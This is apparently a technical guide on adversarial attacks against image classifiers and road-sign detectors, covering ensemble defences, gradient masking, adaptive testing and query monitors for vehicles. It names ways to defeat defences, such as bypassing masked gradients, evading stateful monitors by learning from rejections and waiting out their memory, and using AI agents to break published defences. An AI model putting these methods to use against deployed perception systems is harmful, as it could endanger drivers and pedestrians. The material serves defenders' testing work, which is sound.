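S = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖₂ ‖g₂‖₂)

g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two models' losses with respect to the image. S is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A small step of length ε along g₁ raises the first model's loss by about ε‖g₁‖₂ and the second's by about S · ε‖g₂‖₂. With S = 0.3, this step raises the second model's loss by about 30% as much as a step of the same length along g₂.

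*Learning from Peers* (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) both describe four well-known training methods:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) works on the outputs. Every member should still give the correct class the highest score, but the training rewards members for spreading their remaining scores differently over the wrong classes.
- GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions, which reduces the set of perturbations that fool several members together.
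- DVERGE looks for the faint patterns that each member relies on and that people don't notice. It builds images that exploit one member's patterns and trains the other members to label those images correctly.
- TRS (transferability reduced smooth) penalises similar gradients and also smooths each member's loss surface. Without the smoothing, gradients at right angles on the original image could line up a few steps away.

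TRS is meant to stop attacks from transferring between ensemble members, while Zimmer and Karame measured attacks from outside surrogates. Their finding that less smooth models resist transfer attacks better therefore may not conflict with TRS, though it seems to. In their tests, the learning rate affected ensembles as it did single models.

Newer methods have the same goal. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) presents LOTOS, which reduces how often attacks transfer between members and makes the ensemble more robust to black-box attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) trains a set of image filters so that the same attack affects each one differently. In its tests, PGD images computed through one filter at ε = 4/255 rarely worked through another. This result applies to an attacker who prepares for one filter, but a determined attacker would prepare for all of them.

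### Why several surrogates erode the gain

Using diverse models in an ensemble makes it harder, but not impossible, to attack all of them with one perturbation. Suppose three models have equally strong gradients at right angles to one another. To a first approximation, a perturbation computed on one model does not affect the other two models' losses. But an attacker who follows the sum of the three gradients can, within the same ℓ2 budget, raise each model's loss 58% (1/√3) as much as an attack on that model alone would. A budget 1.73 times as large makes up the difference. With ten such models, the 58% falls to 32%.

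A black-box attacker doesn't have the ensemble's members, but can use several surrogate models in their place. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* explains that diversity shrinks the set of inputs that fool most members, but that an input that fools several surrogates is also more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Attackers can make varied surrogates from a few base networks, according to Wang and colleagues, so building them needn't take much compute. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (2024) applies the idea to physical objects, optimising a texture on three YOLO models so that it also works on two-stage and transformer detectors.

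The BASES attack also uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, BASES with ten ordinary surrogates fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81% of images at ε = 4/255, but an adversarially trained one on only 2.8%. Both targets were single models, but the gap suggests that making each ensemble member robust may matter more than adding members.

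Using very different kinds of model doesn't guarantee safety. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight models for reading ballots, including a transformer, convolutional networks and a support vector machine. In physical tests, attacks computed on one model always transferred to some extent. But the study measures transfer as one minus accuracy on the attacked images, which also counts mistakes a model would have made without the attack, so even a very resistant model would rarely score zero.

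### Six detectors for road signs

In 2024, researchers in China trained six detectors on their own set of road-sign images and attacked one detector at a time, with full access to it. They used TOG, which makes faint changes across the image, and DPAttack, which draws thin patches over the objects. The table gives each detector's mAP on a scale from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks the detector under direct attack.

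| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv7 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RTMDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| TOG on YOLOv3 | 0.054* | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.967 |
| TOG on Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.265* | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| DPAttack on YOLOv3 | 0.082* | 0.836 | 0.893 | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.769 |
| DPAttack on Faster R-CNN | 0.904 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.291* | 0.929 | 0.918 |

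The DPAttack results show that the detectors shared some weaknesses, which would have looked almost independent if the researchers had tested only TOG. DPAttack probably transferred better because it makes large changes to a few pixels, as a sticker would. It did more damage to the other detectors when the surrogate was YOLOv3 than when it was Faster R-CNN. The detectors' scores on clean images were almost perfect, so the images were probably easier than those from a real road. Neither attack targeted several detectors at once.

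The researchers give scores for ensembles of three detectors on VOC and COCO photographs, with and without training for diversity, but none for the combined road-sign detector. The next table shows mAP (from 0 to 100) when the attacker has full access to the first member of each ensemble.

| Images and attack | Ordinary training, other two members | Ordinary training, ensemble | Diversity training, other two members | Diversity training, ensemble |
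|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, none | 55.0 and 55.1 | 59.8 | 56.5 and 55.9 | 60.0 |
| VOC, TOG | 43.9 and 44.4 | 48.6 | 45.6 and 50.4 | 51.2 |
| VOC, DAG | 38.4 and 40.1 | 35.1 | 43.2 and 44.3 | 41.1 |
| COCO, none | 59.9 and 58.9 | 60.5 | 53.4 and 56.7 | 57.8 |
| COCO, TOG | 9.6 and 10.0 | 10.7 | 50.2 and 49.2 | 53.4 |
| COCO, DAG | 19.6 and 19.6 | 22.7 | 46.5 and 47.5 | 43.6 |

Diversity training had its largest effect on COCO, where it raised the ensemble's score under TOG from 10.7 to 53.4 but lowered its score on clean images by 2.7 points. Under DAG, three of the four ensembles did worse than either of the members the attacker hadn't targeted, probably because the attacked member's mislabelled boxes displaced correct ones.

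A fairer black-box test used TOG images computed on a separate YOLOv3. On VOC, these images lowered the ordinary ensemble's score by 9.0 points and its members' scores by 10.0 to 11.0 points. The ensemble still scored about six points higher than its best member, but most of that lead already existed on clean images. Diversity training reduced the ensemble's drop to 3.5 points, largely because each member had become more resistant to attack images computed on another model. On COCO, it reduced the drop from 31.7 points to 13.2.

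In a physical trial, a printed patch hid a person from two of three detectors. A majority vote would have missed the person, while the keep-any rule would have found them. The researchers also used an ensemble in a hacking competition, where it resisted a range of attacks. They disclosed only one of its members to the contestants, so the result depends partly on keeping the others secret.

### A robust model combined with an ordinary one

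Adversarially trained models lose some accuracy on clean images, so an ensemble can pair one with an ordinary model to try to get the strengths of both. One of the nine defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested combines an adversarially trained Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt V2, using a nonlinear rule to balance their outputs. It has 394 million parameters, twice as many as Swin-L alone.

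The pair ranked second among the defences selected from RobustBench, with 58.5% accuracy under the white-box AutoAttack. Yet seven black-box attacks, including GHOST and BASES, fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. It also did worse overall than the model ranked twelfth on the leaderboard, a small vision transformer with 23 million parameters and convolutional layers in front of the transformer.

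Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary member causes the problem. Black-box attackers usually compute their images on ordinary surrogates, which resemble that member. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by attacking each member separately. Anyone considering such a pair should run that test, because an AutoAttack score can miss the problem. Making every member robust is the more cautious choice.

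### Generating new detectors while driving

An attacker has time to study the members of a fixed ensemble. *AdROD* describes a system that instead generates new detectors for each camera frame. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, to turn random numbers into detector weights. Even an attacker who knows the whole design may not know which detectors will process the next frame.

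Generating every weight would take too much memory. For YOLO-small, a compact detector, an ordinary hypernetwork needs 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD keeps the trained weights Θ of each layer and generates only a small correction:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as Θ. With four columns in B and four rows in A, the hypernetwork needs only about 10 million parameters. At four bytes each, that is about 40 megabytes instead of 2.5 gigabytes. Storing ten separate copies of YOLO-small would take about 290 megabytes, so the hypernetwork saves much less space compared with an ordinary fixed ensemble.

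AdROD trains only on clean images. A penalty on correlated weights makes the generated detectors differ. Each detector also receives its own scrambled version of the image, with the pixels rearranged within 4 × 4 blocks, and is trained on that arrangement. A patch that fools one detector therefore reaches the others with its pixels in a different order.

The researchers digitally added a patch from an attack called SysAdv to COCO photographs of stop signs, then tested ten generated detectors on them. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the sign, mislabelled it or placed its box badly. The mAP in the table comes from clean COCO images.

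| Detector | Attack success (%) | Clean mAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-small, undefended | 72.8 | 56.2 |
| Varied weights, keep any detection | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| Scrambled images, keep any detection | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| Both, keep any detection | 19.5 | 42.4 |
| Both, with AdROD's selection rule | 19.5 | 54.1 |

Combining both kinds of variation worked far better than using either alone, but keeping every detection let in so many false positives that mAP fell by 13.8 points. AdROD's selection rule recovers most of this loss by treating disagreement among the detectors as a sign of attack. A patch rarely suppresses all ten detectors equally, so their scores for a hidden sign vary widely, whereas the detectors tend to agree more about an ordinary false positive. The rule keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus weaker ones from the ten places in the image where the detectors disagree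 most. It then adds the results of the unmodified detector. Precision on clean images was 64.6%, compared with 66.6% for the undefended detector.

Adversarial training did slightly better than AdROD when the attacker targeted the same kind of object used in training. A detector trained on patched stop signs had lower attack success rates than AdROD under all four stop-sign attacks in the study, and it ran at full speed. But patches on people succeeded against it about two-thirds of the time, compared with 9% to 17% for AdROD. AdROD is therefore most useful when the defender can't predict which objects an attacker will choose.

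The researchers also gave the attacker access to the hypernetwork. The best such attack used two generated detectors as surrogates and raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.7%. Using ten surrogates, which might be expected to help the attacker, gave a rate of only 15.3%. However, the ten-surrogate patch was also weak against the undefended detector, with a success rate of 22.2%. The attacker may have failed to find a good patch, so the low rate doesn't prove that none exists.

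In an outdoor test with a printed patch, AdROD cut the attack's average success rate to 2.5%. Results were worse in a vehicle security challenge that used a different camera with a wider view. There, two versions of the patch succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames without the defence and in 22% and 31% with it. AdROD doesn't protect against appearing attacks, and its designers say these would need other checks, such as whether an object makes sense in its surroundings.

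### Speed on vehicle hardware

Running ten detectors on every frame is slow, so AdROD has a second mode that normally runs only the original detector and tracks the objects it finds. If an object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system generates detectors one at a time until one finds the object again. The researchers measured both modes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The last column shows how far a car at 40 km/h travels between processed frames.

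| Setup | Frames per second | Distance between frames (m) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-small alone | 66.9 | 0.17 |
| Ten detectors on every frame | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| On-demand mode, no attack | 68.7 | 0.16 |
| On-demand mode, under attack | 13.9 | 0.80 |

The on-demand mode does about 3% more work than YOLO-small alone, so its slightly higher speed is presumably measurement noise. Under attack, it averages 72 milliseconds per frame, which meets the researchers' 100-millisecond deadline for driving, while running all ten detectors takes 185 milliseconds. The on-demand mode protects slightly less well than running all ten, with an attack success rate of 5.8% in the outdoor test.

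A defence that processes few frames per second can still be good enough. In a driving simulator, the researchers had a car approach a patched stop sign. With ten detectors running on every frame, the system never missed the sign at speeds up to 40 km/h, even at only five frames a second. The on-demand mode did well up to 30 km/h at every frame rate, but at 40 km/h it missed more signs when the frame rate was low, because it had too few frames to establish that a sign had disappeared. This mode also can't help if the patch works from the moment the sign comes into view, because the system then has no tracked object to lose. The researchers suggest running the full ensemble at intervals as a fallback.

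These times apply to one small detector on one computer. Six large detectors with different architectures would need more memory and couldn't share weights as AdROD's detectors do. A team should measure the whole ensemble, including the time spent merging boxes, on the product's own hardware while the other vehicle software is running.

### What to do when members disagree

A cloud service can send an image to a person or refuse to answer. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* tests barrier zones on ballots. This multi-model defence answers only when enough members agree. But members also disagree about clean images. If three models are each right 97% of the time and err independently, at least one will be wrong on 8.7% of images. A rule that rejects every disagreement would send all those images for review, and an attacker could flood the reviewers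 by causing disagreements on purpose.

*Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) ranks an ensemble's members by uncertainty for each image and uses only the predictions of the more certain ones. This works if the members fooled by an attack are less certain than the others. But attacks can also produce very confident errors, so a tester should check how often the ranking selects a fooled member.

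Adding a different kind of model can sometimes correct an ensemble's error. In an example from *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity* (2023), two detectors missed a bus, a third falsely detected a person beside it, and the three together still missed the bus. After the researchers added a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the ensemble detected the bus with a confidence of 0.57. This is only one image, but it shows that three detectors can share a blind spot despite their different designs.

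A car can't abstain when its models disagree, so its software needs a rule for each kind of conflict. When AdROD's original detector and its ensemble draw boxes in different places, the system keeps both. If the boxes overlap and the labels match, it keeps the original detector's box, which is usually more accurate. If overlapping boxes have different labels, it keeps only the ensemble's box when that has the higher confidence, and otherwise keeps both. In the simulator, the car began to brake only after detecting the stop sign in at least three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. This lets the ensemble keep doubtful detections without making the car brake for each one. If the ensemble repeatedly fails to recover a lost object, the on-demand mode issues a warning and shuts the ensemble down to save power. The warning may mean that the attack has succeeded or that no object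 was ever there, so the vehicle's designers must still decide how the car should respond.

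## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt to it

A robustness score measures how well a model withstood the attacks in one test. The score may fall sharply under an adaptive attack, which is one designed by an attacker who knows how the defence works. Even a small change to the attack can be enough, as when the detector defence AARD failed once the attack took smaller steps. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

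Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Testing can't rule out every possible attack, so the strength of a robustness claim depends on how much effort went into trying to break the defence.

### Gradient masking

A defence that makes the gradient useless will stop attacks such as PGD, even if adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and one-step adversarial training can produce it by accident. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), defences that depend on gradient masking target weaknesses in some attacks instead of eliminating adversarial examples.

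Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the classifier. Raising a value from 44 to 45 changes nothing, because both round to 32. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the value from 44 to 52 changes the rounded value from 32 to 64, so the classifier receives a change four times as large as the one the attacker made.

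Athalye and colleagues identify three causes of masking in the design of a defence, with a way round each:

- A step such as rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the step as usual, but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged.
- Random changes to the image make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
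- A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

They applied these methods to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masking. The new attacks defeated six of those completely, leaving between 0% and 9% accuracy, and partly defeated the seventh. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255.

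Masking is especially unhelpful against black-box attackers, who never use the target's gradients.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five test results that suggest masking:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
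| Success does not rise with ε | A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows |
| An attack with no budget limit fails on some images | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing |

They warn that these signs may not reveal every case. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows why a tester shouldn't rely on one of them. It describes a defended model that detects defects in photographs of manufactured products. The score is AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing scores 50%. On one dataset, the model scored 97.7% on clean images, 78.2% under one-step FGSM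 and 76.2% under 20-step PGD, with all attacks at ε = 8/255. The study takes the greater damage from the many-step attack as evidence against masking. Yet an adaptive attack that worked through every part of the defence lowered the score to 67.1%, so the standard PGD result had overstated the model's robustness by about nine points. On another dataset, the adaptive attack lowered the score to 55.4%, little better than guessing.

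### A test procedure

A checklist that Carlini and other researchers published in 2019 asks for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and proof that each attack has run long enough. For a black-box threat model, a tester can turn this into six steps:

1. Measure clean performance with the whole defence switched on, and count any images that it rejects.
2. Run strong standard attacks.
3. Recompute the attacks against the defended model, including its filters, detectors and voting rules.
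4. Run transfer attacks from several surrogates, including ordinary models, adversarially trained ones, and one trained on the target's own answers.
5. Run query attacks that use scores and ones that use only labels, up to a stated number of queries.
6. Increase the steps, restarts and queries until the success rate levels off, and vary the attack's other settings.

The first step guards against measuring clean accuracy and robustness on different systems, for example with a detector switched off for clean accuracy and on for robustness.

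For classifiers, the usual choice in the second step is AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of PGD that use different losses, an attack that searches for nearby decision boundaries, and the query-based Square Attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed robust scored much lower under AutoAttack. But a standard suite isn't tailored to a product's own filters or detectors, so it doesn't replace the third step. An object detector also needs a separate attack on each of its losses.

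An adaptive attack has settings of its own, and a poor choice can flatter the defence. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Part of the defence computes a suspicion score p for each image and flags the image if p exceeds a threshold τ. The adaptive attack tries to cause an error and avoid the flag at the same time, by maximising:

L(x_adv, y) − β · max(0, p(x_adv) − τ)

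L is the defended model's loss, and β sets how much the attacker cares about staying below the threshold. The results on ImageNet were:

| β | Accuracy with the defence (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 27.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 34.7 | 2.6 |

At β = 1, the attack was weighted so heavily towards avoiding the detector that it caused fewer errors. Testing only that setting would have overstated the defence's accuracy by at least 7.5 points. Accuracy was still far higher with the defence than without it, so an adaptive attack can weaken a defence without making it useless.

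Djilani and colleagues show what it looks like when an attack levels off. Against their adversarially trained ResNet-50, the transfer attack LGV succeeded on 15.2% of images with its normal number of steps, 16.6% with twice as many and 16.4% with five times as many. More steps would clearly not have helped. TREMBA, which uses queries, rose from 32.7% to 37.8% when the researchers doubled its query limit, so its true ceiling may be higher. (These rates are far above those at 4/255 and appear to come from tests at 16/255.)

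### Nine defences against an adaptive black-box attacker

Until about 2021, researchers tested most new defences against white-box attacks and gave black-box attacks less attention. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 and 0.1, or about 13 and 26 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

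The adaptive attacker had access to as much as the whole training set but discarded the labels. The attacker sent the images to the defended model, trained a surrogate model on its outputs, and ran six white-box attacks on the surrogate. This way, the surrogate learned to imitate the defence as well as perform the task. For comparison, a non-adaptive attacker trained a surrogate on the original labels. On Fashion-MNIST, adapting raised the success rate of one attack by at least 20 percentage points against seven of the nine defences.

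Mahmood and colleagues measured each defence by how many points of accuracy under attack it added to an undefended model. On each dataset, seven of the nine added fewer than 25 points under every attack. The exceptions were partly different:

- BUZz did well on both datasets. It gives several classifiers differently transformed copies of the image and answers only if all of them agree. Its largest version added 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under the attack that worked best on the undefended model, but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.
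- Odds, which uses added noise to detect suspicious images, added up to 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 but averaged only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.
- BaRT applies a random series of image transformations. It passed 25 points only on Fashion-MNIST, where one of its better versions lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

ADP, one of the methods for training diverse ensembles, did slightly worse than the undefended model on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain the CIFAR-10 result. BUZz also uses several models but did better, which suggests that its transformations and its refusal to answer provide much of the protection. Refusing also deprives the attacker of labels for training a surrogate.

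The study excludes adversarial training because the aim was to measure what each defence achieved alone. It also excludes pure query attacks, on the grounds that a little random noise can stop them, but label-only attacks have become much more efficient since then.

Djilani and colleagues have since filled much of the first gap. They conclude that white-box robustness can stand in for black-box robustness, whereas Mahmood and colleagues warn that the first doesn't guarantee the second. The conclusions probably differ because the studies tested different defences. Most of those in the 2021 study transform the image or change the network's design, which can mask gradients. Djilani and colleagues chose adversarially trained models that had already held up against AutoAttack. The clearest exception to their conclusion was the ensemble with an ordinary member. A good AutoAttack score is therefore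 useful evidence of black-box robustness for an adversarially trained model, but weaker evidence for a defence that filters its input or combines different models.

### Letting AI agents look for the attack

Designing an adaptive attack has usually taken an expert, which may be why many teams skip it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the work. They gave each agent the paper and code for a defence and asked for images that defeated it. The test set had 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. In the first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the published defences. In the later version, several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

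These results come from 2025 models, and current agents can probably do better. A defender can use such an agent to look for weaknesses before release, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence of robustness. Attackers can use one too if they can get the defence's code or a good description of it.

The study also found that most published defences are hard to check. The researchers could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers that had made it public. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions.

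### Monitors that watch for suspicious queries

A company that runs its model as an online service can try to catch an attack while the attacker is still building it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this because query attacks involve sending long series of nearly identical images. The monitor condenses each image into a short description and compares it with a store of earlier queries. If the match is closer than a set threshold, the service rejects the query or bans the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such monitor, Blacklight, had cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

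Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, noticed that an attacker can learn something from every rejection about how the monitor judges similarity. They used this to build an adaptive attack called OARS, which raised success rates against four monitors, including Blacklight, from close to 0% to almost 100%.

Developers responded with monitors that reportedly cut OARS's success rate to 0%. One of them, QPA, from *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), judges groups of related queries rather than pairs, because two harmless images can also resemble each other. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested QPA and two other such monitors, GWAD and AdvQDet, against different attacks. GWAD faced a standard query attack, QPA a modified version of it, and AdvQDet a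 new attack designed to avoid detection. The table shows the results. In the table, a restart is a new attempt on the images that had survived all earlier attempts.

| Monitor | Test images | ε | Restarts | Attack success (%) | Queries flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0 | 63.8 | 8.7 |
| GWAD | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0 | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| QPA | 200 from ImageNet | 0.05 | 0 | 59.5 | 17.2 |
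| QPA | 200 from ImageNet | 0.05 | 4 | 67.5 | 20.1 |
| QPA | 200 from ImageNet | 0.09 | 14 | 96.0 | 10.7 |
| AdvQDet | 200 from ImageNet | 0.05 | 0 | 21.0 | 40.6 |
| AdvQDet | 200 from ImageNet | 0.05 | 9 | 39.0 | 54.7 |
| AdvQDet | 200 from ImageNet | 0.09 | 21 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | 200 from ImageNet | 0.09 | 21 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

AdvQDet was the strongest of the three defences, and it still stopped most attacks at the budget used in its original evaluation. The highest attack success rates came from combining more restarts with a larger budget, so they don't show how much each contributed. The attacker could see the model's scores, and Ali and colleagues left label-only attacks for later work.

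None of the monitors' developers had tested them against repeated restarts. A monitor has limited memory and must eventually delete old queries, so a patient attacker can wait for that and begin again. The original tests of GWAD and QPA also relied mostly on the ℓ2 norm. Against QPA, a standard attack succeeded 1% of the time under an ℓ2 budget but 32.5% of the time under a per-pixel budget of 0.05. Ali and colleagues recommend measuring a monitor's false alarms and testing it with per-pixel attacks, several realistic budgets, restarts and an attack designed for that monitor.

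False alarms are a serious problem for traffic signs, which look alike by design. On GTSRB, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 90.7% of "speed limit 30" images as repeats of a different sign, along with 99.5% of "speed limit 80" images and 16.4% of stop signs. A stricter definition of a match lowered these rates to 31.8%, 72.6% and 0.5%. When AdvQDet flags an image, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier image, so such a false alarm can produce the wrong speed limit without any attack.

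Video causes the same difficulty because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed harmless camera stills into a stream of ImageNet queries. Blacklight's false-alarm rate was 42%, mostly because of the stills. Tuning it removed the false alarms but lowered its detection rate from 91% to 54%. Their own monitor also checks whether the model's scores drift over time, as they do when an attacker refines an image. This monitor detected all the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. The paper defines this rate in two ways, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures.

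Their monitor resisted OARS, but so did the three monitors that Ali and colleagues defeated. Their monitor also needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, while the label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed 10 to 20 on commercial services. An attack that short could finish before the monitor detected it. No monitor of this type can detect a transfer attack that works the first time, because there is no series of queries to detect.

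### How many trials a claim needs

Even a well-designed attack gives little information if the tester runs it only a few times. Suppose an attack truly succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate (%) |
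|---|---|
| 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 300 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

With about 30 trials or more, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Some tests on commercial cars used three runs, and three failed attempts can't rule out an attack that works more than half the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail in all three runs 73% of the time.

A claim of 100% robustness should therefore state the number of trials. If no attack succeeds on 200 images, the number used in Ali and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. With 30 trials, a single success raises that upper limit from 10% to about 15%.

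Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. To have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 20% from one of 10%, a tester needs about 200 separate images for each model. Testing both models on the same images can reduce this number. This also helps when comparing a new model version with the old one.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Three hundred video frames from one drive past one sign are closer to a single trial than to 300, because the sign, the light and the camera barely change. The calculation also covers only the attack that the tester ran. Blacklight's 0% came from large tests, and more trials with the same attacks would only have made that figure look more certain.

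## Revalidating robustness with every new model version

A robustness score applies only to the model version that the tester attacked. Version-aware validation, a descriptive rather than standard term, therefore repeats the tests on each new version and compares the results case by case with those from the previous version. Software engineers call this practice regression testing, where a regression is anything that worked before an update and fails after it.

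### What counts as a new version

A version includes everything between the camera and the decision that can change the output. An update can change how the system responds to an attack even if the model's weights stay the same.

| Part of the version | Typical change | Possible effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining on new images | Moves the boundaries between classes |
| Architecture | A new backbone | Changes which surrogates resemble the model |
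| Preprocessing | Different resizing or cropping | Blurs a perturbation or lets it through intact |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, for speed | Tips cases that lie close to a boundary |
| Library code | A new release of the detection software | Alters details such as how the software resizes images or removes duplicate boxes |

Preprocessing alone can greatly change a detector's accuracy under attack. When Winter and colleagues ran the AFOG attack on the detector DETR, changing pixel values by up to 30 on the 0–255 scale, mAP fell from 80.3 to 13.2. AFOG works on a resized copy of the image, and when they returned the attacked images to their original dimensions, DETR scored 66.6. Its weights were identical in both tests, so the resizing accounted for the 53-point difference.

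A product could owe its apparent robustness to a preprocessing step such as resizing without anyone knowing. If an update then changes the size of the camera frames fed to the detector, the protection may disappear. The protection was weak anyway, because an attacker who learns about the resizing can include it when computing the perturbation.

The model's name doesn't identify a version either. Winter and colleagues applied an older attack, TOG, to two implementations of YOLOv3, one that came with the attack's code and one from MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors.

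| Form of the attack | mAP, attack's own YOLOv3 | mAP, MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Any error | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Hiding objects | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Inventing objects | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Relabelling as the second most likely class | 20.5 | 70.2 |

The two implementations probably differ in their trained weights as well as their code, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the code. Still, it shows that a published result for "YOLOv3" may not hold for the YOLOv3 in a particular product. A team should identify each version by the exact files it ships.

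### Newer architectures are not reliably more robust

Upgrading to a newer architecture usually raises clean accuracy but may not raise robustness. Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, running three white-box attacks on each of 14 ImageNet classifiers from three families. They used 1,000 images that every model classified correctly, so that differences in clean accuracy would not skew the comparison. Top-5 accuracy in the table is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions.

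| Model | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 93.5 | 73.3 |
| Inception V4 | 95.3 | 48.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 95.3 | 40.2 |
| MobileNet V2 | 90.3 | 97.6 |
| MobileNet V3, small | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| MobileNet V3, large | 91.3 | 91.1 |

The later Inception models were both more accurate and harder to attack. The small MobileNet V3 was harder to attack than its predecessor despite being less accurate. In the third family, VGG, the researchers compared models with and without batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range during training. Batch normalisation raised top-5 accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but it also raised attack success by 3.9 points for FGSM, by 1.8 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and by 0.6 for PGD, a difference small enough to be chance.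 A team that checked only clean accuracy would have approved the VGG change as readily as the move to Inception V4.

Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025), in *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, tested models from YOLOv3 to YOLOv11 on 5,000 COCO images, using FGSM and PGD in what they describe as a black-box setting. YOLOX, released in 2021, was the most robust. YOLOv4, YOLOv3 and the largest YOLOv11 came next under FGSM, so two of the oldest detectors in the test did about as well as the newest.

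Apostolidis and Papakostas attribute YOLOX's result largely to the way its training matches predicted boxes to real objects. They didn't retrain YOLOX without this feature, so the explanation is a guess. Their PGD attack was also weak, because its step size of 0.1 was at least as large as every perturbation budget they used (0.01 to 0.1). The ranking could change under an attack with smaller steps.

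The objects most affected by the attack also changed between versions, which is more useful to know for release testing. Under FGSM, YOLOX, YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 lost the most performance on small objects, whereas YOLOv10 lost the most on large ones. The most affected classes also varied. Two versions with the same average loss can therefore fail on different objects, and a road-sign team that compared only the averages would miss a new weakness on large, close-range signs.

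### Patches that work across versions

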